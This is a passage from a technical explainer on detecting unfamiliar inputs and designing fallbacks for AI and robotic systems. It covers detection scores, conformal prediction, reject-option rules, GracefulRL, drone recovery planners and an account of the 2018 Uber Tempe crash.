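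A second common score ignores the output and uses the features, the list of numbers z(x) that the network computes just before its final layer. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, as well as a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, in its squared form, is then

D(x) = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

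The matrix Σ⁻¹ adjusts for the normal spread of each feature. If two unrelated features typically vary by 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance D in the first but only 0.25 in the second. The system flags inputs with a large D.

Ensembles take more computing power. Developers train M networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks agree where the data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere. If p_m(x) are the probabilities from network m, p̄(x) is their average, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then the disagreement is

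I(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m(x)).

Suppose two networks both give 50 per cent to "pedestrian" and 50 per cent to "clear road". The average is as spread out as each network's own answer, so I = 0. If one network is certain of a pedestrian and the other is certain of a clear road, the average is again 50–50, but I has its maximum value, 1 bit. The formula therefore distinguishes disagreement between networks from ambiguity that every network recognises. For numerical predictions, developers measure disagreement by the variance across the networks.

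Ensembles fail when their networks all make the same mistake. Rocha and colleagues tested this with data from a known mathematical law. A model that had recovered the exact law could definitively answer 56.3 per cent of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Ensembles of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions, while scores based on distance marked them as the most uncertain.

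### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction chooses the threshold so that the rate of false alarms has a proven limit. Suppose developers collect 99 valid inputs, give each a score that is higher for stranger inputs, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest score. If the next valid input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This holds for any network and any score, however bad. In another version, the system outputs a set of possible answers that includes the right one at least 95 per cent of the time.

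The guarantee limits how often the detector rejects valid inputs, but not how often it accepts invalid ones. In the artificial test by Tsakonas and colleagues, a detector using the standard flow model's own scores still accepted between 94 and 99 per cent of invalid inputs after conformal calibration, compared with 1 per cent for the retrained model. The limit is also an average over all valid inputs. If 2 per cent of valid road images show snow, a detector could reject all of them and still meet a 5 per cent limit.

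Distribution shift, which developers want the detector to catch, removes the guarantee. The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. If developers calibrate in summer and snow raises the scores of all images, a winter image is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. The false alarm rate could then be 5 per cent or 100 per cent. Successive images from a camera also depend on one another, which breaks the assumption even without distribution shift.

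In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch on robots that follow written instructions. An existing method, SAFE, estimates the risk of failure from the internal state of the robot's control model and sets its threshold by conformal prediction. The researchers added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. In simulation with the control model OpenVLA, the detector's score under new conditions rose from 0.59 to 0.80. With two other models on a real robot, it rose from 0.26 to 0.38 and from 0.55 to 0.67. These scores aren't comparable with the AUROC values above, because a detector that always predicts failure gets 0 on this measure and 0.5 on AUROC. The improvement also depends on guessing roughly what kinds of change the robot will meet, so the coverage problem remains.

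### Early warnings in a robot model

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) examines what happens inside a model before it fails. The model, OpenVLA, has 7 billion parameters and converts camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Mahato and Ren ran it 20 times on each of five simulated household-style tasks. It completed 57 of 100 runs with normal images, but only 17 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

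They recorded the activity in one layer of the network at every step, then fitted a simple linear formula, called a probe, to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones. On the failed runs with the black rectangle, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972. For comparison, they made small random changes to the image and measured only how much the robot's actions varied. This method scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The robot's actions were about as consistent just before a failure as at other times, even though its internal activity was measurably different.

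Mahato and Ren qualify the AUROC of 0.972. They fitted and tested the probe on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so it may partly have recognised familiar runs. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, its AUROC fell to 0.689. Steps just before a failure are rare, and AUROC doesn't show how many alarms would be false. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure, was 0.352, where a perfect probe would score 1.

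The researchers also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on runs with normal images and counted the warnings. The best probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Warnings were active during only 2.63 per cent of steps, but each run has many steps. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since the robot often fails with normal images too. Still, an operator who receives about three warnings per run will probably start to ignore them.

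A third change to the images, altered colours, caused no failures in 100 runs. This is odd, given the 43 failures with normal images, and it left no failures to test the probe on. It also shows that a visible change in the input can be harmless.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detection scores have a fundamental flaw that better formulas can't fix. Softmax confidence measures how strongly the network favors one of its known classes over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution, and training a classifier doesn't require it to learn to recognize such inputs. A network trained to tell cars from trucks needs only the features that separate the two. If an image of a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may classify it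 as a truck with high confidence.

They demonstrated this with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. They also tested 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, scores based on the output missed over 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images were also often flagged as unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the networks were reasonably unsure which one to name, and the scores could barely distinguish these photographs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

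The usual improvements helped less than one might expect. To find the best result that any feature-based score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC. As the training set grows, the networks in an ensemble become more certain of the same answers and disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Training a network to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection in most tests, but reduced accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by over 10 per cent.

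An extra "anything else" class worked only for inputs similar to its training examples. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The mathematical guarantee for an extra class concerns inputs extremely far from the data, so it is little help with those nearby.

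Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would not identify the harmful mistakes, because a system can handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly. OpenVLA, for example, coped with the altered colours. Hodge and colleagues describe a sign detector that fails to learn one sign, even though its training images include it, because the developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. A test that compares inputs with the training data would have no basis for flagging that sign.

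Li and colleagues draw a similar distinction, advising that when a hospital's scans come from a new machine, a model that reads them correctly is more useful than one that only flags them. They accept that training on large and varied data generally improves detection, and that existing scores sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests. Their results are therefore a strong argument against relying on such a score alone, but a weaker one against using it as one signal among several.

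Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine a measure of how unfamiliar a robot's observations are with a measure of how uncertain its actions are. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to imitate another network with fixed random weights, using only data from successful runs. The small network imitates well on familiar observations and poorly on new ones, so the difference between the two outputs serves as the score. To measure uncertainty, they use the robot's model to generate many possible movements from the same observation and calculate their entropy. Entropy works better here than variance because a robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two very different but equally good options, which would make the variance high even when nothing is wrong.

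The system raises an alarm only if both scores stay high over a short period, so it ignores strange scenes in which the robot still has a clear plan and brief hesitation in familiar scenes. In five simulated and real environments, it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the existing methods the researchers compared it with. Developers don't need to collect examples of failures, which could be dangerous.

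But an alarm that requires both signals will miss a robot that misreads a strange scene and acts decisively on its mistake, because the robot triggers only one of them. The CoinRun agents that ran confidently past the coin failed in much this way, and OpenVLA's actions predicted its failures no better than chance.

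## What a system can do instead of trusting its own output

Designers must decide what a system should do after it flags an input as unfamiliar. It could decline to answer, give a vaguer answer, stop, land if it is an aircraft, or call a person. Each of these fallbacks has drawbacks, so designers also need a rule for when the system should use one.

### When falling back pays

Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for an error and c for falling back, where c is between 0 and 1. If its chance of success is p, trying earns p on average and falling back always earns c, so trying is better only if p > c. If errors are serious, designers might set c to 0.8, so that the system tries only when p > 0.8. The same reasoning applies with other rewards. In the abstention test by Kang and colleagues, where a wrong label lost 4 points, naming a label was better than abstaining if p − 4(1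 − p) > 0, which also means p > 0.8.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this cost-based approach to a 1970 paper by Chow, who counted costs instead of rewards. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs d, answering with the most probable class costs 1 − p on average, where p is the probability of that class. Chow's rule is therefore to answer only if p is above 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with d = 0.2, it is enough to know whether p is above 0.8. The system answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

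Chow's rule assumes that p is the true probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates of p are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds may help with familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones the estimate of p can be wrong by almost any amount.

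*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) traces part of the problem to how a classifier divides its probabilities. Suppose a camera image is 90 per cent likely to show a snowplough, 9 per cent likely to show a lorry and 1 per cent likely to show a car. A model that learned only lorries and cars must divide all the probability between those two, so even a perfectly trained one gives "lorry" a confidence of 90 per cent. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases of this kind, no fixed confidence threshold makes the right decisions.

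The best rule, they show, adds a second term for unfamiliarity. The system should reject an input x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max_y p_in(y|x)) + c_out × p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in.

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input and c_out the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one. The ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) measures how common x is among unfamiliar inputs relative to the training distribution. Suppose both penalties are 0.1 and the model is 99 per cent confident. The first term is then 0.008. If x is five times as common among unfamiliar inputs as in the training distribution, the second term is 0.5 and the system should reject x despite the high confidence. If c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

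Developers can't calculate this ratio because they don't know which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. Narasimhan and colleagues replace it with an ordinary detection score, or estimate it from unlabelled data that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Both versions roughly matched or beat existing methods on standard image collections, but they have the same weaknesses as the detection scores they use.

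### Blending a prediction with a default

Rejection is all or nothing, but a system can also rely on its model partially. TrustMix, the method by Ziomek and colleagues, leaves a trained model unchanged and mixes its prediction with a default:

p(y|x) = T(x) p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) p₀(y|x).

The model's prediction is p_f, the default is p₀, and the trust T(x) is a number between 0 and 1. A small network calculates T(x) from a score, usually the Mahalanobis distance, for how far the input deviates from the training data. All the network's weights are positive, which guarantees that trust never rises as the deviation grows and that it approaches zero for extreme deviations.

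For numerical predictions, the mixture has the mean μ = T f + (1 − T) μ₀ and the variance

σ² = T σ_f² + (1 − T) σ₀² + T(1 − T)(f − μ₀)².

Suppose the model predicts 10 with a variance of 1, the default is 2 with a variance of 4, and trust in the model has fallen to 0.2. The combined mean is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. The variance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.16 × 64 = 13.64, far more than that of either prediction. Most of it, 10.24, comes from the last term, which reflects the gap between the two predictions. If trust falls to zero, the variance drops back to 4. For the strangest inputs, the system therefore reports the same variance as its default, even if the default is wrong.

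Unless the developers specify otherwise, TrustMix defaults to the mean and variance of the model's own predictions on the training data. This assumes that answers far from the training data are distributed much like those within it, which no amount of training data can confirm. If a model learned to predict stopping distances from data on dry summer roads, its default in deep snow would be the average summer distance, which is dangerously short. Someone who knows how snow affects stopping distances would have to set a more cautious default.

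Ziomek and colleagues measured the effect of this choice on artificial data with ten input variables. They trained networks on values between −1 and 1 and tested them on values between −2 and 2. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened. When the typical size of the answers shrank with distance from the training data, the ordinary network scored 11.29, TrustMix with the standard default scored 0.71, and TrustMix with the correct default scored 0.66. The best possible score was 0.64. Using the wrong default added only 0.05 to the penalty, but the true answers were also fairly close to what that default assumes.

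Results on real data varied. On distorted photographs of faces, the penalty fell from 8.36 to 1.57, compared with 2.12 for a simpler method that widens the margin of error as the deviation grows. For a model trained to predict ratings from Amazon reviews and tested on Yelp reviews, the penalty fell only from 1.72 to 1.47, and a competing method did equally well. On distorted images in classification tasks, TrustMix's confidence matched its accuracy at least as closely as any competing method's did, but its likelihood scores were not consistently better.

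TrustMix needs no unfamiliar examples to set the trust curve, because even familiar inputs deviate from the average by different amounts. But the curve is useful only if deviation predicts error. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that deviation and error put the inputs in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orderings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.49 for the faces and 0.08 for a model of a cargo ship's engine power, so a large deviation in the ship data gave little indication of whether the model was wrong.

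### Training a model to stop

Both approaches so far add a fallback to a finished model, whereas *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the fallback into the model by reinforcement learning. Developers often reward language models only for success, so a wild guess earns a higher reward on average than admitting defeat. The paper instead gives a reward of 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, as above. The obvious objective is the average reward, J = p_S + c p_F, where p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, fallback and error.

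Ordinary policy gradient methods, which adjust a model in small steps to raise its average reward, often fail at this. Early in training, the model might succeed in only 20 per cent of its attempts. If c is 0.4, trying earns 0.2 on average and falling back earns 0.4, so each step makes falling back more likely. Falling back is the right choice at the model's present skill, but the model then stops getting the practice it needs to improve.

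The model then gets stuck, because each training step gets smaller as the rarer outcomes become less likely. For example, a simple model with one adjustable score for each outcome might now succeed 1 per cent of the time (p_S = 0.01), err 1 per cent of the time and otherwise fall back. Its average reward, J, is 0.402. The slope of J with respect to the success score is p_S(1 − J) = 0.01 × 0.598, or about 0.006, and it approaches zero as successes disappear.

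The new method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E).

The logarithm of p_S falls without limit as p_S approaches zero, so the objective strongly penalises giving up completely. In the same example, the slope with respect to the success score is about 0.59, roughly a hundred times as large. Arora and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the slope stays away from zero near "always fall back" and "always fail". The proof concerns the average slope, which developers in practice estimate from a limited number of attempts that may not include any successes.

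The change also affects which behaviour is best. Suppose a model solves a problem with fixed probability q each time it tries, and can choose only how often to try. If q ≥ c, the logarithmic objective is highest when the model always tries, as under the threshold rule. If q < c, the objective is highest when the model tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, that fraction is 40 per cent, whereas under the threshold rule the model would never try. These extra attempts keep the model learning, but half of them fail.

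In the first test, SafeMaze, a small network has to find its way through a maze within 50 steps. It can also walk down a clear passage to a safe square, which counts as falling back. With two standard methods and c = 0.4, the network soon went to the safe square every time. Lowering c to 0.1 for one of these methods made it stop using the square entirely. GracefulRL learned both to reach the goal and to use the safe square, and it reached more goals with fewer errors than two improved versions of the standard approach. With c = 0.8, however, it too ended up always falling back when each update used 16 or 32 attempts, and it kept some successes only with 64.

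Arora and colleagues then trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. Each problem came with an instruction about how cautious to be, and each instruction had its own value of c. On AIME, a difficult American school competition, the most cautious instruction reduced the larger model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

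The model gave up very few correct answers for this, but its remaining answers were not especially reliable. The least cautious setting produced 79.1 per cent errors, so it solved at most 20.9 per cent of the problems, which means the most cautious setting solved at most 17.8 per cent. The most cautious setting therefore declined at least 73 per cent of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it gave were wrong. Under the threshold rule with c = 0.8 and accurate probabilities, fewer than a fifth of its answers would have been wrong.

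In Minesweeper, the fallback improved performance as well as safety. The player tries to uncover squares on a grid without hitting hidden mines, and falling back means surviving until the last turn without clearing the board. A language model rewarded only for clearing the board did so in 67.4 per cent of games and made a fatal error, such as hitting a mine, in 17.0 per cent. With GracefulRL and c = 0.5, it cleared the board in 77.4 per cent and made fatal errors in 6.0 per cent. Without a reward for surviving, errors became more common late in the game, when only a risky move could still earn a reward. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reward for safe play also kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

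### Hard problems and unfamiliar ones

These tests mostly used problems similar to the training problems. The Minesweeper boards were new and allowed 12 turns instead of 8, but the rules and the grid were the same. The main test on less similar problems was AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions about subjects such as medicine, history and moral dilemmas. The mathematics model had not trained on such questions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with how often it was right to decline, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590.

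So the instructions about caution still worked outside mathematics, but the score is modest. In the test, 44.7 per cent of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that declined every question would score about 0.62 on the whole set. This comparison is rough because the published scores are averages and the share of unanswerable questions differs between datasets.

AbstentionBench also includes questions that are unanswerable because they omit a fact or contain a false premise, even if their subject is familiar. Arora and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't separate questions nobody could answer from questions that are too hard for the model, and that their model declines both.

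A hard mathematics problem often produces signs of trouble that the model can learn to use. In one published example, the model was solving a problem about marbles when it derived that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, noted the contradiction and declined to answer. An unfamiliar input may not produce any contradiction. The CoinRun agents ran smoothly past the coin, and a model that has learned to stop when its reasoning stalls would have had no reason to stop. The experiments therefore support GracefulRL as a way to reduce guessing on hard problems, but provide little evidence about whether it teaches a model to recognise unfamiliar ones. Arora and colleagues also didn't test coding agents or long tasks, where a wrong action can do more damage than a wrong answer.

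### Recovery plans for robots

A drone that outputs "I don't know" is still in the air, so it also needs a fallback movement, such as flying to another landing site, and the time it takes to choose one matters.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the delay with a system called AESOP. A small language model converts a description of what the drone's camera sees into a list of numbers and compares it with lists from earlier, uneventful flights. This takes a fraction of a second. If none of the earlier lists are similar, a large language model receives the description and decides whether the drone should continue or go to one of several recovery sites.

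The large model is slow, and a recovery site that was within reach when the alarm sounded may be out of reach by the time the model responds. AESOP therefore constantly plans one path to the destination and one to each available recovery site, and makes all the recovery paths share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the large model should need. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared steps, usually slowing down, and can still reach every site when it finishes them. Sinha and colleagues prove that if a recovery path exists at the start and the large model meets its deadline, the drone always has at least one recovery path and reaches the chosen site within a fixed time.

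In each of 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the recovery site that the language model chose. A planner that maintained recovery paths but did not account for the model's delay reached it in 23 per cent of the scenarios, and one that began planning only after the alarm reached it in 15 per cent.

The 100 per cent figure measures how often the drone reached the chosen site, whether or not that site was a good choice. In a separate test with written descriptions of unusual scenes, the best language model, GPT-4, called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step over a network connection. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would fly about 47 metres in that time, compared with about 4 metres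 in 1.5 seconds.

AESOP's recovery sites are fixed in advance, so one may be unsafe when the drone needs it, for example because of a fire. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a later system from the same research group that finds sites during normal flight. A model that interprets images marks possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists dangers to expect, such as high temperatures or people nearby, in 4 to 16 seconds. The drone stores both outputs.

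When an alarm sounds, FORTRESS compares the objects around each point with the stored dangers and searches for a path that reaches a landing place while avoiding every area too similar to a stored danger. The comparison takes about 0.01 seconds and the search 1.3 seconds. Because it considers combinations of objects, it can accept a ladder but avoid a person standing on one.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced a safe plan for landing a drone on a roof more than 90 per cent of the time. A planner based on AESOP avoided collisions but didn't consider other dangers, and it sent the drone towards a rooftop party and a fire engine. Another planner, which kept 4 metres away from every detected object, often found no route. However, FORTRESS depends on a separate monitor to detect failures, so it can't help when the monitor misses one.

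### Asking a person for help

The usual fallback for a classifier is to send doubtful cases to a human expert. A language model can tell the user that it is stuck or hand the task to another model. Handing a case to a person can work well if the task can wait and the person has expertise the system lacks, as when a specialist reviews an X-ray the next morning.

Requests for help can easily outnumber the people available to answer them. In the earlier example, a fleet makes a million trips a day, and one in 10,000 includes something unfamiliar. A detector that caught all 100 of those trips but also raised a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary trips would make about 50,000 requests a day, of which only about one in 500 would concern something unfamiliar. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce the workload, but it would then miss more of the real cases. The mentor algorithm by Plaut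 and his co-authors, which asks for help less and less often, avoids this problem only in theory.

Ganai and colleagues consider it impractical for robots in open environments to rely on human intervention, because too many different things can go wrong. Help can also come too late, since a car at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres in the 10 seconds an operator might need to understand the scene. A vehicle that asks for help therefore needs another fallback, such as slowing down, to keep it safe without the operator while it waits.

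### Conditions for a safe fallback

A fallback has to be available in the situation where the system needs it. In the simulated city, FORTRESS failed to find a plan only when people or other hazards occupied every roof. Lohn's car can't hand over control because its passenger is asleep. A software agent can restore a damaged database only if someone saved a copy, and it can't take back a payment that has already gone through. Designers can sometimes guarantee a fallback by restricting normal operation, for instance by making the agent save a copy before each change. AESOP similarly rules out any movement that would leave the drone without a recovery path.

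The system must also detect the problem, choose a fallback and carry it out before harm occurs. FORTRESS takes about 1.3 seconds just to choose, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 18 metres in that time. Preparing options in advance makes the choice faster, but the options can go out of date. In one FORTRESS simulation, a falling skydiver and a box blocked the planned landing spot on the ground, so the system had to plan a new route to a roof.

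Finally, the fallback has to be safe where the system uses it. Landing is safe on an empty roof but not in the middle of a party, and a stopped car is an obstacle in some places. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment what the system should do immediately after each kind of alert, and how to assess the consequences. But developers can't inspect every future landing site, so systems such as FORTRESS rely partly on learned models to assess safety, and these can also fail on unfamiliar scenes. On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS's safety check missed 18 per cent of the unsafe scenes with one language model and 49 per cent with another. A simpler fallback, such as hovering in an area that people have already cleared, depends less on such assessments, but it is available only where someone has prepared it.

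## Self-driving cars that carried on in situations they misread

A fallback only helps if something triggers it in time. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman after its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds. In 2026 Waymo driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Both companies had already collected a lot of driving data, but most driving is uneventful.

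### The curse of rarity

Mineault and colleagues cite *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) when they compare digital twins with self-driving cars. Liu and Feng argue that most driving data contain very little information about dangerous events, because these events are so rare and depend on so many variables, including the weather, the road and human behaviour. Engineers often call this the long-tail problem, after the shape of a probability distribution with many unlikely events, but Liu and Feng consider the shape unimportant.

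They show mathematically how rarity slows learning. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ in small steps. For each step, the training program takes a batch of n examples, calculates the change Y_i that example i calls for, and averages them:

μ̃ = (1/n) Σ_i Y_i.

Suppose that ordinary examples call for no change on average, so that only dangerous events B carry useful information. The program could then count every ordinary example as zero, which gives a second estimate, μ̂. Both estimates are correct on average, but μ̃ is much noisier because the ordinary examples cancel out only over many batches. If dangerous events have a probability of 10^(−r), and the typical size of Y_i is the same for both kinds of example, then

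Var(μ̃) ≥ 10^r × Var(μ̂).

For an event that appears in one example in a million, r = 6, and the variance is at least a million times as large. Since the variance of an average is inversely proportional to n, the program would need batches a million times as large to remove the extra noise. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which is true in terms of r. In terms of probability, the minimum ratio doubles when an event becomes half as common. Safer driving makes the problem worse because the car records fewer dangerous situations.

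The assumption about ordinary examples fits some tasks better than others. In Liu and Feng's example, a program learns to steer simulated traffic to cause crashes, and it learns almost nothing from uneventful traffic. But a network that learns to recognise pedestrians benefits from ordinary footage of people on pavements, even if it later has to find someone in an unusual place. Liu and Feng say the theorem's conditions simplify the analysis and need not hold strictly in practice.

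Their figures for recognition don't depend on the theorem. Researchers can correct for image collections in which some classes are much rarer than others, but the corrections usually work only up to a ratio of about 1,000 to 1 between common and rare classes. In safety-critical driving tasks, the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. A crash can also result from a series of misclassified frames that may each be harmless alone, and a particular series is much rarer than any single error in it.

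Testing is also slow because these situations are rare. If human drivers have a certain kind of crash once in 100 million miles, a company would have to drive its car about 300 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car is no worse. Many of those miles would be out of date once the software changed. Liu and Feng estimate that road tests of safety need hundreds of millions of miles. CCAT, the research centre Liu directs, estimates that encountering such situations repeatedly takes hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

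One remedy is to train the software on more examples of dangerous events. The carmaker Tesla has proposed finding them by comparing its software's decisions with those of human drivers, and developers can generate others in simulation. Liu and Feng also hope for models that generalise better, since people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Engineers could also make dangerous events less common, for instance with formal rules that enforce defensive driving or with sensors built into the road. Liu and Feng warn that extra sensor data can make decisions slower and sometimes worse.

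A rare event isn't necessarily an OOD input, because it could appear a thousand times in a very large training set and still be a tiny share of it. But a finite set of footage will miss the rarest events. If an event occurs in one frame in a billion, a random sample of 100 million frames has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

### Operational design domains

Makers of automated vehicles limit what their cars may encounter by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive. The first US federal policy on these vehicles, published in 2016, recommended that the definition include speeds, road types, geographical area and environmental conditions.

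In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how Uber limited where and in what conditions its test cars could drive themselves. They could do so only on routes the company had already mapped. In Tempe, Arizona, Uber also set a top speed of 45 mph (72 km/h) and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but it permitted tests at night.

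Uber's software would not start outside the mapped routes, and it sounded an alert before a car left them. If the person in the driver's seat didn't take over, the software slowed the car gradually. Uber relied on that person to judge other conditions, such as the weather.

A map boundary is easy to detect, so it makes a good trigger for a fallback. Unusual behaviour by other people is much harder to detect, and it can occur inside a design domain defined by roads, speeds and weather.

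### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself along one of these routes in Tempe at about 71 km/h. The road was dry and had street lighting. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across it where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at about 63 km/h, and she died.

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two: in one it hit a bent bollard, and in the other it hit a parked car after the operator had steered away from oncoming traffic. This record gave little information about how the software would handle a person in the middle of the road.

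The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her, which also changed its prediction of her path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
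| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its class. For example, it expected a vehicle or a bicycle to follow its lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road.

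The software never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Specifically, the software did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and measured their speed. A stable pedestrian label might therefore have been enough for it to predict that she would cross.

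Correct predictions would have left time to brake. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact with 2.5 seconds left, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's braking limits. When the software identified the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 40 metres to stop.

Even then the car did not brake immediately. The developers had defined an emergency as needing a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After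 the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them, braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

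The main fallback was therefore the operator, who was looking at her phone. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little to counter people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

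Uber's system first failed to recognize a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road, a sight that may well have been rare in its data. But people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and failing to plan for them was an ordinary design error. So was discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Neither error depended on how much footage the company had collected.

The software also handled uncertainty badly. It had a label for unknown objects, and its labels kept changing, which indicates uncertainty much as disagreement within an ensemble does. A cautious design could have slowed the car until the labels settled. Uber's software instead turned uncertainty about what the object was into a definite prediction that it would not move. The fallback then failed because the developers had delayed and limited the braking and relied on someone who was not watching.

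After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassifies it, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften an impact. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That supports the view that these faults were fixable, but it provides little evidence about how the software would handle the next unusual situation, because Uber already knew exactly how this crash happened.

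### Waymo's freeway failures in 2026

Waymo's cars have no operator in the driver's seat. The company began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News. Five months later its cars began driving into construction zones.

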